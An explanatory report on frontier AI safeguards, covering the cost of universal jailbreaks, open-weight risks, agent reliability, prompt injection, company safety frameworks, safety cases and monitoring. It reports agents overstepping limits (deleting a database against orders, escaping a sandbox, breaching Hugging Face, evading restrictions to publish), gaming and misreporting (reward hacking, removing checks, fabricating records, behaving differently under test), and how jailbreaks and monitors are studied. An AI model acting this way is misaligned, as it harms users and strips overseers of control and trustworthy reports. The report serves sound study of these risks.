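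A model's settings can matter as much as the length of the conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with attacks spread over several messages. The attacks succeeded 88% of the time with the model's reasoning mode off and 43% with it on, so a single published score would be badly wrong for some users.

Another AI model usually marks the answers, which introduces further errors. Business Standard reports that AI judges may miss harmful information, or give higher marks to longer answers or to models from their own developer. For example, a judge may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains dangerous content. Anthropic recommends comparing the judges' marks with those of human experts.

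Many tests of safeguards also contain straightforward tasks that strong open-weight models can already do, according to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation*. Blocking those requests denies an attacker very little.

### Hours of expert work

AISI tests safeguards by having its experts pose as malicious users and recording how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it produces answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

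Tests of this kind on biological misuse found a fortyfold difference between two models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. The second model took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

The two attacks worked about equally well once the experts had found them, so the extra hours reflect a stronger defence. But two models are a very small sample, and AISI also finds large differences between recent models from different developers. Some of the increase may therefore reflect who built the second model rather than general progress over six months. The seven hours also apply only to the first person to find the attack. If that person publishes it, anyone else can use it within minutes until the developer fixes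 the weakness.

In a later study, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for two of the strongest deployed defences, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5.

Safeguards are much weaker outside biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies compares five hours of work to bypass safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI offers two explanations. Developers build some classifiers for only one category, and categories with few innocent uses are easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Cybersecurity misuse is difficult to block because defenders and attackers often ask the same questions.

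Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

### The price of a jailbreak

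FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures the strength of safeguards in dollars. In tests completed in July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four companies. They generated 1,000 attacks by randomly combining 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. An experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

The researchers tested attacks on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They screened the attacks on small samples, then ran the successful ones on the full set. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

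| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one area. Breaking it for cyber threats alone cost $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Newer models were not always better defended. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biological jailbreaks that expert attacks found in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in every other area.

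The counts of successful attacks are probably too low. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones as successful. The researchers also ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning setting, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

The prices are less reliable than the ranking. They apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they cover only the cost of getting answers. Timm and colleagues checked that the answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were accurate, so a working weapon would cost far more than $58.

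Even if none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands of working ones could remain. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which require more resources but can be particularly effective against strong defences.

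Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety at Google DeepMind, responded that the results should not be read as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security. That is fair, and FAR.AI doesn't claim otherwise, but Gemini still failed against common attacks that two competitors withstood.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned the test into a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under it, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably yields practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks defences that other developers already use, but one that passes may still be insecure because the standard covers only some attacks and harms.

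This avoids the very hard question of how much security is enough. Governments can also use the standard now. FAR.AI suggests making it a condition of public procurement, or using it to decide which models need closer testing. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about stopping people who want to use AI for maximum harm, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. FAR.AI now argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences exist.

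The standard has two problems. First, its test set contains only harmful requests, so a developer could pass by making a model refuse anything that mentions chemistry. Combining the standard with a measure of wrongly refused requests, as Artificial Analysis does, would fix this. Second, a developer could train a model against the listed attacks without making it much harder to break in other ways. FAR.AI withholds details of the successful jailbreaks from the public and plans to revise the standard, which should help, but the revisions will need continued funding.

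Counting jailbreaks also gives a minor one the same weight as a disastrous one. Anthropic points out that companies and governments have no agreed severity scale, and has proposed one for discussion. It has also opened a programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. A scale would help officials who might otherwise demand that a model have no jailbreaks at all. While Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable to the public, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a news report that raised this demand as one option for its return, but warned that "perfect jailbreak resistance may be impossible".

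### The weakest model within reach

Because attackers can choose which model to use, the price of harmful help with a task is roughly the cost of breaking the least protected model that can do it. If all four models in FAR.AI's test could do the task, that price would be $58. Making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not change the price, and making only Grok harder to break would raise it to just $278. The price would reach $14,000 only if both weaker models improved.

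FAR.AI acknowledges in its announcement that some attackers will give up after a refusal, or attract attention while they try several models. Strong safeguards at one company therefore have some value even when a competitor's are weak. They are much more valuable when only that company's model has a particular capability, because an attacker who needs it cannot switch to another model.

The best safeguards have improved a great deal, but other companies have been slow to match them. Timm and colleagues note that Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and that OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. In July 2026, 14 months after Anthropic's deployment, two major competitors' safeguards still failed against common attacks. At the doubling times of seven and four months used above, capabilities grow by a factor of 4 or 11 in 14 months. Scientific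 difficulty explains little of this lag, because the methods were public and already in use. The weaker companies could have shortened it by spending more on safeguards.

The strength of safeguards also varies within a single company. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in certain settings where they operated a computer. In some tests they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons. Timm and colleagues later found no universal jailbreaks in the newer Opus 4.8, but they tested only its text responses, not its behaviour as an agent. A company can therefore do very well on the leaderboard and still have a product with weak safeguards.

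### Why open-weight models escape most of the layers

Most of the safeguard layers work because the developer controls the computer the model runs on. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere without the classifiers. The developer cannot see the requests, close an account or check who is asking, and protecting the weights is pointless when they are already public. Trained refusals remain in the downloaded model, but AISI reports that basic techniques can remove them cheaply. The developer also can't fix the copies people already have.

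Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. FAR.AI, for example, used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of its harmful test requests, and used other open-weight models to rate them because proprietary models frequently refused. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without outside classifiers because a motivated attacker would not install them.

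Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also describe significant benefits of open weights, including more research, wider access and greater transparency. Restricting open-weight models would therefore reduce these benefits.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising, because a user cannot recover knowledge just by switching off a refusal. Bengio and colleagues find that this may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But developers struggle to find everything harmful in such large datasets. Some knowledge is also too useful to remove, since the skills needed for legitimate programming can help with cyberattacks. AISI considers it unclear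 how precise and effective the technique can be in practice.

Safeguards on hosted models can still delay misuse. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare before malicious actors can practically use a dangerous ability. Its trends report puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If a dangerous ability first appears in a well-protected hosted model, defenders may have only about that long before people can download a model with the same ability.

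## The reliability of AI agents in use

An AI agent can also do damage when its user means well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after being told not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Both agents had seemed capable in internal tests.

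Suppose a bank wants an agent to handle refunds. Watching it process one refund correctly shows that it is capable, but not that it is reliable when a customer phrases the request oddly, or secure when somebody sends an email designed to make it pay the wrong person.

### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ, if errors are independent and a single error ruins the task. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes only 37% of 100-step tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right completes 90%. To complete 99% of them, it has to get 99.99% of steps right.

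Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none, so better recovery can help as much as a tenfold cut in errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, attributes the growth in those horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

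Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same idea to time. In his model an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Doubling the length of the task then squares the chance of success, and the 50% time horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The horizon at any other success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times as long. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model predicts:

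| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |

Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the delay is still about two years. Nobody has properly checked the bottom rows of this table. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

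### Two time horizons for one model

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was only 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, at least two hours less than predicted by Ord's formula, which assumes a constant error rate. Claude Opus 4.5 fell proportionally further short. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives it a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, while the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. METR has since corrected an error that affected its measurements.

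The most likely explanation is that the time a person needs for a task is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI model. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is then about 4.9 hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 44 minutes, because it fails so many of the harder tasks even when they are short. Although the error rate within each task is constant, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon instead of the expected 32%.

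In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that when METR ran the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so that would be expected if the runs were independent. A firm that sees an agent fail therefore shouldn't assume that a second attempt will work. It can learn a lot by running its own typical tasks several times each before it relies on the agent.

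Another explanation is that agents become less likely to make an error as a task goes on. Ord adopted this view in February 2026, but Zhao shows that the success curve alone cannot establish it, since a mixture of tasks, each with a constant error rate, can produce the same curve. Zhao then compared repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a declining error rate in any model. For several leading models, the results pointed towards a rising rate. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint that relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics, and its results depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

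The estimate for Mythos is weak in any case. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. If the true 50% horizon were 9.6 hours, the shortfall would disappear, and an error that large would not be surprising. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR also calculates both horizons from one fitted curve, so a poor fit can distort the ratio between them. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fit a more flexible curve and find that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

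In November, METR published a larger test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that real work shows the same weakness. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could do with 80% success in OpenAI's own research grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but this kind of work is closer than a self-contained programming problem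 to what most employers would want from an agent.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a flight booking. The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random.

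From these runs they calculated 12 measures in four groups:

- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same result each time, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- Robustness: whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed formats and broken tools.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the consequences are.

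Over two years of new models, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the GAIA benchmark. Agents handled broken tools well but often made mistakes when a request was simply reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were minor. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

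The Princeton paper and Kwa and colleagues' paper measure different things, which is why their findings seem to conflict. Kwa and colleagues credit reliability with much of the growth in time horizons. The Princeton paper measures the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs of a task scores 0.36 on it, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A new model that always succeeds where the old one always failed is therefore much more useful, but its consistency score is the same.

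The finding means that newer agents' remaining mistakes are still hard to anticipate, not that these agents make as many mistakes as older ones. A bank would prefer an agent that fails on a random 2% of cases to one that fails on the same 40% every time, but predictability still matters because staff could handle the difficult cases themselves if they knew which ones they were. Agents' confidence has become more accurate on average, but on the GAIA benchmark they have not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

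The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. They used only one agent set-up for each benchmark and relied on an AI judge to assess safety. Their tests cover accidents and ordinary variation but not deliberate attacks.

### Cheating and planted instructions

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, covers both attacks and reward hacking. Across 25 scenarios, iAfrica reports reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With only 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may not mean much. The gap between their models and those of xAI and Google is too large to dismiss for that reason.

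Reward hacking is an especially troublesome kind of unreliability because the failure looks like a success. An agent that has to clear a backlog of complaints might close them all without reading them, and the manager's figures would show the backlog as cleared. Telling the agent not to cheat may not help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects more than 3,000 examples from ordinary use, some of which cost thousands of dollars. The examples show that the problem occurs outside laboratories, but not how often.

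Prompt injection is a security problem because the agent follows instructions that an attacker planted. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the least resistant, at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, but this evidently did not lead to a favorable result for Nvidia.

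A rate of 2.3% would be good for many kinds of accident, but attackers can keep trying. An agent that opens email from strangers could meet hundreds of attacks, while one that reads only internal documents may never meet any. In an earlier public contest run by Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and every model failed against some of them. The resulting paper, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American state institutes, so the developers know about the problem. For now, an organisation that deploys an agent should assume that somebody will eventually hijack it, and limit what it can do if that happens.

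### Precautions for an agent that outruns its reviewers

METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a company can run many copies at once. Suppose the bank's agent handles 1,200 refund requests an hour and a clerk can check 20. Checking every request would take 60 clerks, and the bank could just as well have those clerks issue the refunds without the agent.

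Limited permissions still work at this speed, as long as ordinary software outside the agent enforces them. The bank could allow refunds of up to £100, and only to the card that made the original payment. The software would then block a payment to a stranger, even if an email had tricked the agent into attempting it. A limit on each refund is not enough, though, because 1,200 wrong refunds of £100 in an hour would cost £120,000. If genuine refunds come to about £8,000 an hour, the bank could also stop the agent when the hourly total reaches £10,000.

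A staged rollout works too, because the checking happens before the agent reaches full speed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a pilot. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 cases in a row without an error. The agent can process them in two and a half hours, but clerks need 150 hours to check them. Even an error rate of 0.1% means more than one wrong refund an hour at full speed. A pilot with honest customers also does not test the agent against prompt injection, and the bank has to repeat the pilot when the developer changes the model.

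Human approval fails if it applies to every action, because either a queue builds up or clerks start to approve whatever appears on the screen. It can work for a small share of cases. If 2% of requests are for more than £100, two clerks can deal with the 24 that arrive each hour. The bank should select these cases by the size of the refund and how hard it would be to reverse, since an agent's confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes. Clerks also need to see the original records, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing summary.

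A log can record an agent's actions however fast it works, but it can prevent harm only if a person or program checks it in time. Automatic alarms can flag unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in refunds to new customers, but if staff take 30 minutes to respond, the agent will have handled another 600 requests. The log should also record what happened to the money, because reward hacking makes the agent's own reports of completed tasks untrustworthy. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

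Rollback depends much more on the type of action than on the speed. The bank can reverse an entry in its own accounts, but it may never recover money that has left for another bank, and it cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's details to a stranger. Holding each refund for an hour would give the alarms time to work and would barely inconvenience customers who are used to waiting several days. A hospital has fewer such opportunities. It can restore an altered patient record, but it cannot undo a dose that a nurse has already given. An agent that prescribes drugs would therefore need a clinician's approval for each prescription, even if this makes it hardly any faster than the staff it was meant to help.

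## Deciding whether safeguards are sufficient

A hospital can require a clinician to approve every prescription, but by the time it buys an agent, the developer has already decided that the underlying model is safe enough to sell. The largest developers make that decision under frameworks they wrote themselves. The main commitment in each framework is that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have stated safeguards in place before it uses the model further. In the notation used above, the company promises that S will not fall below C at certain points, for certain dangerous abilities. The promise costs little at first because the expensive safeguards are required only once a model reaches the threshold.

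An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies. All three policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were too weak, but they also allowed the company to update the policy as it learned more about the risks. From the start, therefore, each company could change its own conditions for halting.

### How the three frameworks differ

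OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the company's capability scale to two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* itself requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before OpenAI deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

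These thresholds apply to three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what already exists, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI put several other dangers into "research categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests. These include long-range autonomy, the undermining of safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Requiring risks to be measurable is understandable, but it leaves out some of the dangers that worry alignment researchers most, because those dangers are the hardest to measure.

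Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its tests also have alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the company's rule that, after an alert, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council must review and approve a response plan. The rule is more specific about who must approve the plan than about what the plan must contain. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, through usage rules and investigations. The same ability could therefore trigger extra safeguards at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

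The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more specific about misalignment. Once a model could do enough AI research, the company had to identify the most relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors. The version in force since February 2026 relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps and drops the earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate.

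In all three companies, insiders make the final decision. At OpenAI, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

### A safety case in four premises

A threshold determines when safeguards must be sufficient, but not what counts as sufficient. Developers increasingly want to show sufficiency with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

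In sketches of safety cases from 2024, Anthropic considered it probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally ending in a limit on the probability of catastrophe, and expected that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Most of those pages would support four premises:

1. Tests put an upper limit on what the model can do.
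2. The safeguards cover everything dangerous within that limit.
3. The safeguards will hold in real use.
4. If they don't hold, someone will notice in time to prevent serious harm.

Monitoring is meant to catch errors in the rest of this argument. Suppose a company is 90% sure that it has judged each of the model's abilities, the coverage of the safeguards and their strength correctly, and 90% sure that monitoring would catch a mistake in time. If the possible errors are independent, the chance of at least one misjudgment is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and the chance that monitoring also misses it is a tenth of that, 2.7%. But a model that can fool its testers may fool its monitors too. If monitoring fails only when one of the other judgments is wrong, the combined risk is 10%, almost four times as high. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer has to show that its monitoring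 does not share the weaknesses of its tests.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test can set an upper limit on a model's capability only if the model fails part of it. When a model completes nearly every task, its score is a lower limit, as with METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In June 2026, METR arrived at three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. A safety case would have to use the longest of the three, because an average of incompatible estimates is not an upper limit.

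Tests can also miss an entire type of behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited use by staff, it did things that OpenAI's tests had not covered. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results for a public programming contest only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions called for a public submission, and the model spent an hour getting around its restrictions to make one. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, so testing them had not revealed the problem. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and at least six later record-breaking entries cite it.

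A developer can answer that it does not need an exact limit if it leaves a margin, as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to do. If a company tests its models every six weeks and the time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.3 between tests, so the alert should go off at about 77% of the dangerous level or lower. In practice the margin needs to be larger, because capability often jumps with a new model and because the scale would not have measured the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model.

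In response, OpenAI keeps changing the tests and treats early use as part of the testing, with few users, close monitoring and the ability to stop. This approach is sensible, and it did catch the problem. But in adopting it, OpenAI concedes that tests before deployment do not establish the upper limit alone, so the argument has to rely more on safeguards and monitoring.

### "Cannot rule out" as a finding

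Developers can also deal with an uncertain limit by assuming the worst. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, and several companies had taken the same position on biological weapons in 2025. "Could not rule out" describes the state of the evidence and does not mean that the model has the ability, or even that it probably does.

Acting on it can still be right. Let q be the probability that the model is over the threshold, H the expected harm from using such a model without the extra safeguards, and c the cost of the safeguards. If they would prevent all of that harm, they are worth having when:

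qH > c

If a harm would cost 50 times as much as the safeguards that would prevent it, the safeguards are justified once the probability of the harm exceeds 2%. A company that waited for proof that the harm would occur would adopt them far too late.

Once tests saturate, a company can rule out little for any new model. Either the strictest safeguards become routine, which is expensive but safe, or managers begin to treat "cannot rule out" as a formality. Outsiders can't tell which is happening, because the phrase could mean a probability of 3% or 80%. A company could fix this by publishing its estimate of q, which would also let others check the accuracy of its estimates over several models.

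As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as Critical for 25 days before designating it Critical on 1 September. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, where it had previously required this only for reinforcement learning and evaluations. A significant number of the jobs it had paused were still on hold on 18 August.

### Astra's release and the successor that OpenAI held back

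Astra went to its first outside customers on 3 September, two days after its Critical designation. OpenAI's framework therefore allows the release of a model rated Critical if the company judges the safeguards sufficient. That judgement involved at least three arguments, because the safeguards differ for each group that uses the model.

OpenAI has to justify its safeguards separately for each group of users, because evidence that they are sufficient for one group does little to support the case for the others. For ordinary users, the argument is that they cannot get dangerous help, and the evidence is that the standard version of the model rarely completed a request for a proof-of-concept exploit. This argument doesn't apply to vetted defenders, because their version usually completed the request. For them, OpenAI has to rely on having chosen the right people and on protecting their accounts.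 For its own staff, OpenAI mainly has to show that the model will not take harmful actions that nobody asked for.

The claim about the model's own conduct is the weakest, at least on the public evidence. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked outside targets without being asked. This is evidence against the claim, though AISI was unsure how well the simulations applied to real use.

OpenAI also held back its next model because of the model's conduct. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed in September that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

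OpenAI thus released a model that it rated Critical and withheld the successor. The two decisions are consistent if the company weighs conduct separately from capability, as it should. A very capable model that follows its instructions may be safe to release with restrictions, while a slightly more capable one that ignores its instructions may not be. But the Preparedness Framework defines its tracked categories by what a model can do, and OpenAI's explanation refers to its general standards, not a particular threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how often a model may exceed its authority before OpenAI holds it back, or what had to improve before the company could go ahead with GPT-6.2. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports OpenAI's statement in August that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework.

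### Models that recognise a test

A safeguard may work in every test and fail in use because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Some models often reason about what an evaluator wants, which OpenAI calls metagaming. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, surprisingly, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated how often they ignore warnings in use. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

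That result supports using the tests to compare models. It gives less support to a safety case, which depends on how often a model will misbehave, not only on whether it will misbehave less than its predecessor. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on the purpose the model infers for a test, so the gap could run in the opposite direction for a later model that infers a different purpose. OpenAI also finds that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

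OpenAI's main response is to give AI "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. These agents alter tasks and environments, watch what the tested model does, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI wants to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

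An audit can prove that a failure is possible by finding it, but the less skilled the auditor, the less convincing it is when an audit finds nothing. Developers could measure an auditor's skill by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the auditor finds. Even a very good auditor would not establish how often a failure occurs in ordinary work. To measure that, OpenAI uses monitoring and replays of real tasks. Rare failures may take a long time to appear with these methods, and when a safeguard blocks an action, developers cannot see what the model would have done next.

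Safeguards are sometimes not switched on. OpenAI has acknowledged that it intentionally left them off in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three companies during tests. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports criticism from Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that published evaluations may not have been representative of how the companies actually used them.

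Capability tests often require turning the safeguards off, so the safety case for such a test cannot rely on the evidence about safeguards in the product's safety case. The developer needs a separate argument that the test environment will contain the model.

### Whether someone would notice

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run that used tools. Gioino reports that the monitoring failed to flag the agents' actions in the Hugging Face incident.

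OpenAI has since replayed the records of that incident through its expanded system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The alert came more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is a fairly easy test, because the people who improved the system knew what had gone wrong.

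An incident on 20 September is better evidence because OpenAI had not staged it. A configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But a company learns of its successes much more easily than of its failures, since an incident that no monitor flags may never appear in the statistics. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators used AI tools to review the agents' records, and Chan described those tools as "super, super unreliable".

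The most likely cause of several safeguards failing at once is that models become harder to monitor as they improve. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes down, and Astra's written reasoning was already less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, evidence about how well monitoring works will go out of date along with the rest of the evidence.

### Safety cases for training runs

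OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes applying this kind of argument before a model is finished. It says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

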